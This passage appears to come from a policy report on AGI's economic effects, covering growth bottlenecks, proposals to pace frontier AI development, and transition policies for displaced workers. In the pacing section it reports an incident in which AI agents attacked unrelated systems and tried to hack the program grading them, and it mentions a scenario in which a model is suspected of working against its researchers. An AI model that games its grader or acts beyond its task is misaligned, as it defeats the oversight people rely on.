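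Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* offers a better reply to the argument that slow adoption will keep growth slow. Suppose AGI doubles the economy's potential output every year, but actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between them each year, a rate that would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, so closing even a small part of the gap adds a lot of output. Actual output grows by 3.5 percent in the first year and 56 percent in the fifth, and nearly triples over the five years.

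Slow adoption can't hold back growth for long if potential output keeps doubling every year. But before AGI, it may not double that fast, because some tasks still depend on people. Slow sectors also slow growth more if nothing can replace what they produce. A drug company that discovers medicines a hundred times faster gains little if hospitals have no time to test them.

### Buyers, investors and cyber attacks

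An economy's output is also its income, so there is always enough income to buy everything it produces. Growth can still stall if the people who receive that income neither spend nor invest it. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, almost all the gains go to owners of capital. For growth to continue, they would have to spend or invest the extra income, and firms invest only if they expect customers.

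This could delay growth considerably, especially if displaced workers cut their spending before new investment replaced it. It is a weaker reason to expect slow growth for 15 years, because governments and central banks can support demand. Diane Coyle raises a related problem in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Most economic studies of AI are about how much it could raise productivity, and few are about what people would want the extra output for. She argues that new technologies increase growth by meeting human needs. An AI that halved the cost of writing reports nobody reads would save some money but create little demand for more reports.

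Cyber attacks could do damage sooner than AI brings most of its benefits. Jones argues that weak links slow the gains from AI but make harm easier, because an attacker has to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at software could help someone disable the financial system long before it can run a care home. However, experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) expected AI to help defenders by finding and repairing software flaws, though they also expected it to make impersonation and other attacks on human trust more effective.

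Losses from attacks would have to be enormous to rule out double-digit growth. If attacks suddenly began to cost 5 percent of output in an economy growing by 15 percent, growth would fall to about 9 percent that year. It would then return to 15 percent unless the losses kept rising as a share of output. In the United States, 5 percent of output is more than $1.6 trillion a year. Fear of attacks might reduce growth more than the losses themselves, because banks and power companies could refuse to let AI control their systems, which would slow adoption.

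### Whether growth needs automated research

The condition about research doesn't have to be met for growth to exceed 10 percent for a few years. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent with hardly any contribution from faster research, because AI takes over existing work so quickly and investors supply so much capital. One such year could be enough to win the bet against Moll.

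Sustaining growth at that rate is different, because eventually there is no more existing work to automate. Better machines then have to provide much of the growth, and automated research would have to supply those machines. But research has bottlenecks too. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports scenarios in which AI takes on the non-physical part of research, and research output rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only doubles in some other fields.

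If new ideas normally raise productivity by 1 percent a year, doubling research output raises it by about 2 percent a year at first. A 15-fold increase in every field would raise it much faster, at least until good ideas became harder to find. A bottleneck in laboratory experiments is a good reason to expect a slower start, but growth could still explode later because progress in one field can speed up the others.

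### Gains that GDP misses

GDP mostly counts what people pay for. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute with her landlord, instead of paying a solicitor $300, may get equally good advice. GDP falls by $300 unless she spends the money on something else. Statisticians also have trouble measuring improvements in quality, so a school whose pupils learn twice as much with AI tutors might appear to produce the same amount of education as before.

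Business accounting causes further errors in growth statistics. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that companies often record the cost of training models and refining data as a running expense, so statistics don't count it as investment, even if the models remain useful for years. GDP figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution because they include huge spending on data centres, while understating how much AI helps the rest of the economy.

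Moll and Imas therefore acknowledge that AI could benefit people more than GDP shows. But the measurement error would have to be implausibly large to hide double-digit growth for long. If living standards rose by 10 percent a year while the statistics showed 2 percent, after a decade people would be more than twice as well off as the statistics suggested. Kokotajlo has a different objection to GDP. He worries that people could lose control of AI while growth is still normal.

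### Bottlenecks before and after AGI

Cunningham argues that most discussions of bottlenecks aren't about AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. If production still has to wait for a person because no machine can do her job, AGI by this definition hasn't arrived. He concludes that economists who cite bottlenecks predict modest growth because they assume AGI is decades away, and he wants to know why they are so confident.

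To show what would happen afterwards, Cunningham imagines 100 million AGIs that can each do one person's work and that double in number every year. They soon make up most of the labour force, so labour also roughly doubles every year. In a standard model where labour receives two thirds of income, doubling labour raises output by about 59 percent, even before anyone builds more machines. Cunningham's figure of a third is too low. Investment and faster research then push output towards doubling every year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

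His argument is convincing for that definition of AGI, but weaker for the more common one, which covers only cognitive work. An AI could outperform every accountant, lawyer and programmer while builders and nurses remained scarce. Human bottlenecks would then remain after AGI until robots could do physical work too. Laws that require a human signature could remain even after that, although Cunningham expects the incentive to get around them to become very strong.

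The case for Moll and Imas's claim that growth will stay below 10 percent for the next 10 to 15 years depends on when AGI arrives. Erdil thinks there is an even chance of full automation by 2040. If he is right, human bottlenecks could slow growth for most of that period. If AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel expects, their case would rely much more on shortages of robots, materials and energy holding growth down for another decade. But Cunningham's argument gives no reason to expect growth to take off before AGI, while some essential work still needs people.

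## Public reaction and efforts to slow AI development

Economic models of AI usually leave out how people will respond to it. Korinek and colleagues, for example, assume that governments do nothing new before 2030. But people who lose work to AI, or expect to, may vote for politicians who promise to restrict it. AI companies may also slow down after an accident or under pressure from their own staff. Such responses could affect both when AGI arrives and how much the economy changes before then.

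### Brakes on development and brakes on use

A restriction on development, such as a limit on the computing power companies use for research, delays more capable AI but lets people keep using existing AI. Firms continue to adopt it, so more of the economy can change before AGI. If a restriction moved AGI from the end of 2030 to the end of 2031, output would need to grow by about 15 percent a year, instead of 19 percent, to double before AGI.

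A restriction on use has the opposite effect. Suppose laws reserved so much work for people that by 2030 firms used AI for only 20 percent of suitable work, instead of the 40 percent in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. The productivity gain would fall from about 3 percent to 1.6 percent. AI companies could still improve their models almost as fast as before, slowed only by having less revenue to spend on chips. AGI would then arrive in a more ordinary economy, as Yudkowsky expects.

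It isn't always obvious whether a rule will slow the development of AI or only its use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its chips among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. A regulator wants more safety research. If the company takes the extra chips from customers, they can use AI less, but its capabilities advance on the same schedule. If it takes them from capability research, AI reaches each level of capability later. Even when the chips come from customers, the extra safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe in the model, from 75 to 51 percent under pessimistic assumptions and from 25 to 14 percent under milder ones. Those numbers depend on how well safety research works, which is very uncertain.

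### Public opinion and restrictions on use

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Democrats (76 percent) and most Republicans (54 percent) thought it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half gave high priority to competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

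People are worried about jobs even though unemployment is only 4 percent. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who still has his job but imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

Such worries are hard to turn into law. In the poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither, so neither party has an obvious advantage. People can also tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without considering any tradeoffs, and support for a particular law would probably be lower once they heard its drawbacks.

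Schools have acted sooner than Congress. In September, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These measures slow the use of AI, but they will hardly affect economic output before 2030 because most of the students are years away from their first job.

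Opposition to data centres could slow both the development and use of AI, because the same chips can train models or serve customers. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before November's midterm elections. But a company that can't build in one county can often build in another. Even if chip purchases stopped completely for two years, AGI might be delayed by only about one year.

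### Calls for a slowdown from inside the industry

Some of the strongest pressure to slow AI development comes from people who work on it. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, has 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. That request is much easier to sign than a call for an immediate slowdown, which the letter doesn't make.

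On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

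Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single day. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training as well as releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build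 powerful AI first and would give up great benefits.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research.

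OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help but companies could get around them, for example by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Its perplexity score would be terrible whenever a Z appeared in the test.

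### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which AI does a growing share of AI research. The researchers add a restriction to the model and see how much later each milestone arrives. Because the inputs are uncertain, they get a wide range of possible delays and report the median.

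The number is small because Anthropic is postponing only the pretraining run. Its staff and their AI agents can keep testing ideas, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. In the model, each day of postponed pretraining therefore sets back progress towards dangerous capabilities by one to two hours. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still hardly change when somebody builds dangerous AI. The delay may also be worth more than 2 or 3 days if it prevents someone from stealing the model.

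The project estimates longer delays for other restrictions:

| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
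| 60–90 day wait | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Capability research limited to 15% of computing power | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

The figures for the 60–90 day wait are generous because they are based on the wait starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement in an AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model behind these figures to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

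Waiting periods delay progress less than one might expect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. If all research stopped for 60 days after each one, the total delay would be 360 days, almost three times what Gould and Bostock found. If AI contributes less to research than the project's model assumes, a waiting period would delay progress even less, because it restricts only AI's contribution.

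In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that his own proposals wouldn't add that much time.

Of the proposals to slow AI, a limit on research computing is the most likely to produce a transformed economy before AGI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes making companies move computing power from capability research to other uses, with independent auditors verifying how much goes to each. In its example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers, and the rule raises the customers' share to 51 percent. Such a rule would slow AI development and probably speed up its use, since more computing power for customers should make AI cheaper.

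*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a cap on computing power for AI research with a waiting period before deployment, if politics allows, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period does more in the long run. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes another idea, in which outside assessors judge how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe. The government could then require that risk to stay below, say, 1 percent a month, which would still allow a risk of about 11 percent over a year.

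Competition with China also limits how far the United States can slow down alone. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues answer that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. This effect probably wouldn't be enough to allow the much longer delay that the AI Futures Project proposed in July, which would postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project thinks this would require an international agreement.

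### The dispute in Washington

Congress had passed no new law on the pace of AI by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described agreement on federal rules as almost unimaginable in 2026. By late October, AI executives' warnings were irritating politicians, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a growing political liability.

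David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He argued that big labs with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of complying, but businesses that make many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

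Sacks has a point about audits and risk assessments if the law covers small developers. But Amodei's proposals target frontier companies, and a waiting period would hold back the leaders most, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A company trying to shut out its competitors would be unlikely to choose that rule. Safety advocates also object that small models can be dangerous, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

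In September Sacks had argued instead that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Anthropic's delay shows this is true of a single company. However, a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

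In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects the government to try to control the pace of AI soon, either because progress frightens policymakers or because harmful incidents keep happening. He worries that policymakers will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one beforehand. States can also act without Congress. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas.

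### Whether warning signs lead to action

Christiano expected widespread alarm before AGI, because weaker AI would already have changed so much. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, fears that people outside the AI companies may not see the most important changes in time. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, she pointed out that AI can become dangerous without being released. A company whose AI is good at AI research could use it internally to make much faster progress, and other dangerous abilities might follow sooner than outsiders expected. Cotra thinks the time between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence could be a year or less.

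She doesn't expect benchmark scores to alarm people. Models approach the maximum score on one set of tests, researchers write a harder set, and the scores start climbing again. Even a perfect score on the tests available when she spoke wouldn't have convinced her that an AI could take over the world. She would like companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, even for unreleased models. She also wants to know how many code changes AI both writes and reviews, and how many decisions managers leave to it. The clearest sign would be a company's researchers making discoveries faster than before, but it would come very late.

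Events in 2026 give Christiano some support. The Hugging Face incident did little damage, but OpenAI paused training for two weeks afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader change in how the labs thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic then delayed a training run, although it had not had an incident itself. So warnings do lead to action, at least inside companies, but the action has been small. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

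The slow response of governments supports Cotra. If society has only a year to react, eleven weeks without a law is about a fifth of that time. Her forecasts also suggest that the year may begin sooner than she thought. In the interview, she expected AI to be better than the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. But predictions she made in January 2026 were starting to come true by March, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

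Evidence also suggests that important progress happens out of public view. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

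Even so, AI companies are less secretive than Cotra feared. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its own research AI does and has begun working with embedded evaluators. But without a law, companies can still choose what to report.

Some safety measures could make progress inside AI companies harder to see. Anthropic has postponed releases of frontier models, which keeps them away from criminals but also from businesses and outside researchers. Postponing a release slows the use of a model but not AI development, because the company can still use the model to build the next one. The longer companies hold models back, the less the public can learn about the state of AI from the products it can buy.

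## Economic policies for the transition

A slower pace of AI development would give governments more time to prepare, but they would still have to decide how to support people who lose work. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Daron Acemoglu signed too, despite his low 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity. The signatories want institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, but they don't recommend any particular policy. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, compared the situation to driving in fog (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*).

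The most important thing governments don't know is whether displaced workers will have other jobs to go to.

### How the size of the shock changes the policy

In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, about 3 percent of American workers have to leave office occupations by 2030, while wages in other occupations rise by 6 percent because employers there need workers. The policy problem is helping people change occupations, and retraining or a temporary pay top-up can help. In the extreme scenario, office employment falls by more than a fifth, or roughly 22 million jobs. Care homes and building firms can't absorb that many people at once, however well trained they are, so many would need income support for a year or more.

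*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), an assessment from outside the AI industry, matches policies to four scenarios for the next 30 years. In one, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs the United States lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. In the most severe, 6 percent of workers lose their jobs permanently over three decades. That is still much less disruptive than losing a fifth of office jobs by 2030, because retirements can absorb more of a slow decline.

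Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that ties its proposals to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people who have used them up, rules on how fast firms replace workers |
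| Above past peaks | Long-term income support, possibly a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes |

Unemployment is a poor trigger for the most generous measures. In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, but unemployment reaches only 11.9 percent. That is lower than in the 1930s, when unemployment stayed above 14 percent for years, so the United States would still be in Anthropic's middle tier. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labour force participation and the labour share, and these should probably count as much as unemployment.

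### What a lower labour share does to tax revenue

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent, so it collects 21. That is close to the average US federal tax rate of 20.6 percent. Dynan and colleagues assume the 15 percent rate for the extra capital income that AI generates. That rate is low partly because the tax code treats new equipment generously, and partly because shareholders pay no tax on gains until they sell.

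| | Wages | Capital income | Revenue from both taxes | Revenue from a 35% tax on wages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60% | 60 | 40 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Labour share 45%, same output | 45 | 55 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| Labour share 45%, output up 32% | 59 | 73 | 25.7 | 20.8 |

If AI only moved income from workers to owners, tax revenue would fall by 7 percent, or by a quarter in a country that taxed only wages. But with the growth in the extreme scenario included (last row), a government that taxes both kinds of income would collect 23 percent more than before.

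But spending tends to grow with the economy. American lawmakers have kept most spending outside pensions and health care roughly constant relative to GDP for decades. To keep revenue at 21 percent of output, the government in the example would have to raise its tax on capital income from 15 to 17.7 percent. If unemployment were eight percentage points higher than usual, paying $30,000 a year to each of the additional 13.6 million unemployed people would cost about $410 billion, a little under 1 percent of GDP in that scenario. Covering those payments as well would require a capital income tax of 19.4 percent.

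The real increase would be larger, because firms can deduct the cost of worn-out machines and investors can move money abroad. Even so, a country that had become a third richer could afford to support its displaced workers if it was willing to tax capital more.

Dynan and colleagues find the same weakness in the actual tax system over a longer period. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent 30 years later. If AI added a percentage point to annual productivity growth and all the extra income went to owners of capital, debt would end up 49 percentage points lower than projected. If well-paid workers shared in that income, debt would end up 94 points lower, because wages are taxed more heavily than capital income.

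### Help for people between jobs

American unemployment insurance usually pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Its advantages over a new programme are that it already exists and that nobody has to prove AI caused the job loss. Its main limitation is how soon it ends. An office worker with a 20 percent chance of finding a job each month has about a one in four chance of still being unemployed after 26 weeks. In the extreme scenario, the chance of moving into a different kind of work can be as low as 3 percent a month. At that rate, five in six people would run out of benefits before finding work.

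Congress could extend unemployment benefits. People search harder for work as their payments run out, so an extension could reduce their effort, but this matters much less when there are few jobs to find. Anthropic cites evidence that extensions during the 2008 recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. Old computer systems are a more practical problem. Many states still use them to run the programme, and during the pandemic these states took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Replacing the systems would be useful in any scenario.

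Wage insurance supports people who find a new job at lower pay. The United States has tried it under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs because of international trade. Those aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year would get $5,000 a year. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, which found that this kind of support shortened unemployment by almost four months on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. It also paid for itself through extra taxes and savings on benefits. Evaluations in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, as Anthropic acknowledges. Congress let the American programme lapse, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can join.

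Reviving it for AI could be unfair. A former lawyer and a lifelong care assistant might do the same job for the same wage, and only the lawyer would get a top-up. Officials would also struggle to establish why someone was laid off. An insurer might cut its claims department partly because of AI and partly because of a merger or higher interest rates. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends improving the general response to economic shocks instead. It gives the example of radiologists, who are in greater demand than ever, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would become redundant. Training subsidies for displaced radiologists would have been wasted. This is a good argument for helping anyone who is laid off, though doing so would cost more.

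Trade Adjustment Assistance also paid for up to three years of training. Participants earned more over the following decade, but the annual gain had faded by the end, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. Other American training programmes have had mixed results. The best ones screen applicants and prepare them for occupations in which local employers are hiring.

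Retraining is nevertheless the most popular of these policies among economists. In Karger and colleagues' survey, which included 69 economists, 71.8 percent supported it. Their support makes sense if AI changes the economy gradually, as most of them expect. But training doesn't create jobs, and Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) repeats a former labour secretary's description of much of the American system as "train and pray". Long courses would be especially risky if AGI came early, because someone who started a three-year course in 2027 could graduate just as AI became able to do the work.

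### Paying people or employing them

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It would reach people whom unemployment insurance misses, such as graduates who have never had a job. But paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

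A basic income becomes easier to afford as capital income grows. In the worked example, paying for it entirely through the tax on capital would raise the rate from 15 to about 54 percent with today's income shares. In the extreme scenario, the rate would be about 39 percent, including the increase needed to keep other revenue in line with GDP. Cancelling existing benefits would reduce both rates, but many poor households would lose out because much of the money for a universal payment goes to people on middle incomes. For this reason, Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues against equal payments and for spending the money on new jobs and a targeted income floor.

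A negative income tax is a cheaper way to guarantee an income. The government might pay $15,000 to someone who earns nothing and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar earned. A person earning $20,000 would receive $5,000, and anyone earning $30,000 or more would receive nothing. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, makes this its central recommendation after assessing 24 policies with an automated system of several agents. The automated scores are weak evidence, but the policy suits a shock of unknown size because it costs little extra if few people lose their income and expands automatically if many do.

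Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who wants work. Only 13.7 percent of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey supported one, compared with 37.4 percent for a basic income. The general public supported both. Dynan and colleagues cite a separate survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a future in which machines did almost all paid work. Guaranteed public jobs were the most popular response, at 39 percent, ahead of a basic income at 31 percent. Two thirds thought such a future would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity.

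Public employment on this scale has a precedent. In the 1930s two federal programmes each employed about 3 million people, out of a labour force of 50 million. The same fraction today would be about 10 million people per programme. Construction now needs skilled workers and expensive equipment, so Dynan and colleagues suggest employing people to care for children and older people instead. A public employer could be particularly useful in the extreme scenario, because it could give former office workers the experience that private care homes look for. However, it might also hire people away from those care homes.

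### Taxing capital or owning part of it

The simplest way to collect more from capital is to raise existing taxes on company profits and investment gains, but higher rates would discourage some of the investment that growth depends on in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. A tax on consumption would avoid much of this effect, since wealthy people would pay when they spent their gains rather than when they invested. But it would raise little from owners who kept reinvesting.

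*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, which customers would pay at the point of sale. For now it would raise very little. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have combined revenue of $110 billion a year, as Cotra forecast for December 2026, a 10 percent surcharge would bring in $11 billion, enough to pay $30,000 a year to fewer than 400,000 people. Even on $2 trillion of revenue, it would bring in only $200 billion. An AI company using its own models for research makes no sale, so unless the law covered internal use, the surcharge would slow the use of AI more than its development.

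Governments could also own shares in companies. Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that people with few savings when AGI arrives might be unable to support themselves afterwards. A public fund could pay them dividends, or each person could hold shares in an individual account. Dynan and colleagues think public ownership would be harder for later politicians to reverse than a tax, and harder for companies to avoid, because companies try to reduce their taxes but want to pay their shareholders. They also list difficult choices, such as whether the fund would use its votes to influence companies and whether it would buy into AI companies before they go public.

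Public ownership could supplement other income by 2030, but it couldn't replace wages because it would take too much capital. At a 5 percent return, paying one person $15,000 a year takes $300,000 of capital. Paying the whole US population would take about $100 trillion, not far below the $117 trillion that the Anthropic Institute's model projects for the entire American capital stock in 2030 without AI.

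Anthropic wants to start investment accounts for everyone immediately, funded partly with shares in AI companies. It concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At a 7 percent return, $1,000 invested at the start of 2027 would be worth about $1,225 at the start of 2030. AI shares suit the purpose in that they would probably do well if AI replaced many workers. But they would do badly in an investment bust, when people might also lose their jobs, so the accounts should hold other shares too.

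### Advice from AI companies

The two best-known policy papers come from companies that would pay some of the taxes and whose products might cause the unemployment. Jacobs and Imas (2026), both economists at Google DeepMind, compare eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, written for the DeepMind Institute. They judge each policy by its effects on people's welfare and democratic power, by its feasibility, and by whether it would still work if AI developed differently than governments expected. The last test is especially useful because a policy such as wage insurance can work well in a mild shock and do almost nothing in a severe one.

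Anthropic's paper is more detailed about benefits than about who would pay for them. It says the company is willing to pay its "fair share" and lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but it doesn't yet advocate any of them. It does support rules that would slow the replacement of workers if unemployment reached about 10 percent, provided the rules applied to every firm. Such rules could reduce Anthropic's sales.

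*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that social contracts usually come from pressure by the people affected, and that AI companies can't write one for a public that hasn't decided what it wants. American office workers are badly placed to apply that pressure. Fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised. But office workers can vote, and they far outnumber the factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports.

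Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, is less worried about finding the right design. Most people at any given time already have no job, because they are children, retired or caring for someone, and governments know how to support them. He argues that more productive technology makes supporting them easier. The worked example supports his view that this is affordable, but a welfare state built for pensioners and children would still need new rules for millions of healthy adults, who currently lose their benefits after six months.

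### What legislatures have enacted

By the end of June 2026, American states had mostly passed laws that protect particular jobs or keep people involved in particular decisions. In 2025, Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California law now defines community college faculty as human. Several states, both conservative and liberal, have followed a 2024 California law that requires human judgement when algorithms help decide matters such as health insurance benefits.

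More ambitious measures were still proposals. Bills in New York would tax companies that replace workers with AI or deny those companies subsidies, and New Jersey legislators had introduced bills for a right to retraining. A bipartisan bill in Congress would make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI. Brookings described Washington as mostly at an impasse over AI and jobs, although the Trump administration favours training. The federal government has also begun putting money into investment accounts for newborn children, who will reach working age in the 2040s.

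None of the state laws that Brookings describes as enacted would give a displaced worker an income. That may do little harm while unemployment is 4 percent. But in the extreme scenario, most of the job losses come in the last year or so before 2030, and a legislature that waited until then to design a new benefit would probably be too late for many of the people who needed it. Congress could avoid this delay by deciding now that unemployment benefits will last longer whenever jobs become scarce.

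## Scenarios told as stories

Economists can use a model to calculate how far office wages would fall if AI took over 30 percent of the economy's work, but not to predict whether Congress would extend unemployment benefits in time or how people would vote if it didn't. Some forecasters therefore write the coming years as a story in which companies, workers and governments react to one another. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote as their best guess at how AI might come to surpass people.

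### How forecasters write a story

They began with the months up to mid-2025, decided what would probably happen next, and continued period by period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. To keep the story realistic, they extended existing trends in computing power and test scores, ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments, and asked more than 100 people for comments.

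Telling a scenario as a story forces writers to put events in order and decide how people respond to them. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American company's best model in February 2027, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In one of the story's two endings, a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using a newer model that some researchers suspect of working against them, partly out of fear of losing to China. Economic models don't include events like a theft or a close vote, though either could matter more than the elasticity of substitution.

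Concrete stories are also easy to check afterwards. Kokotajlo wrote one in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. According to *AI 2027*, the earlier story got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step in writing.

Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. It feels much more likely than that, because a reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one likely.

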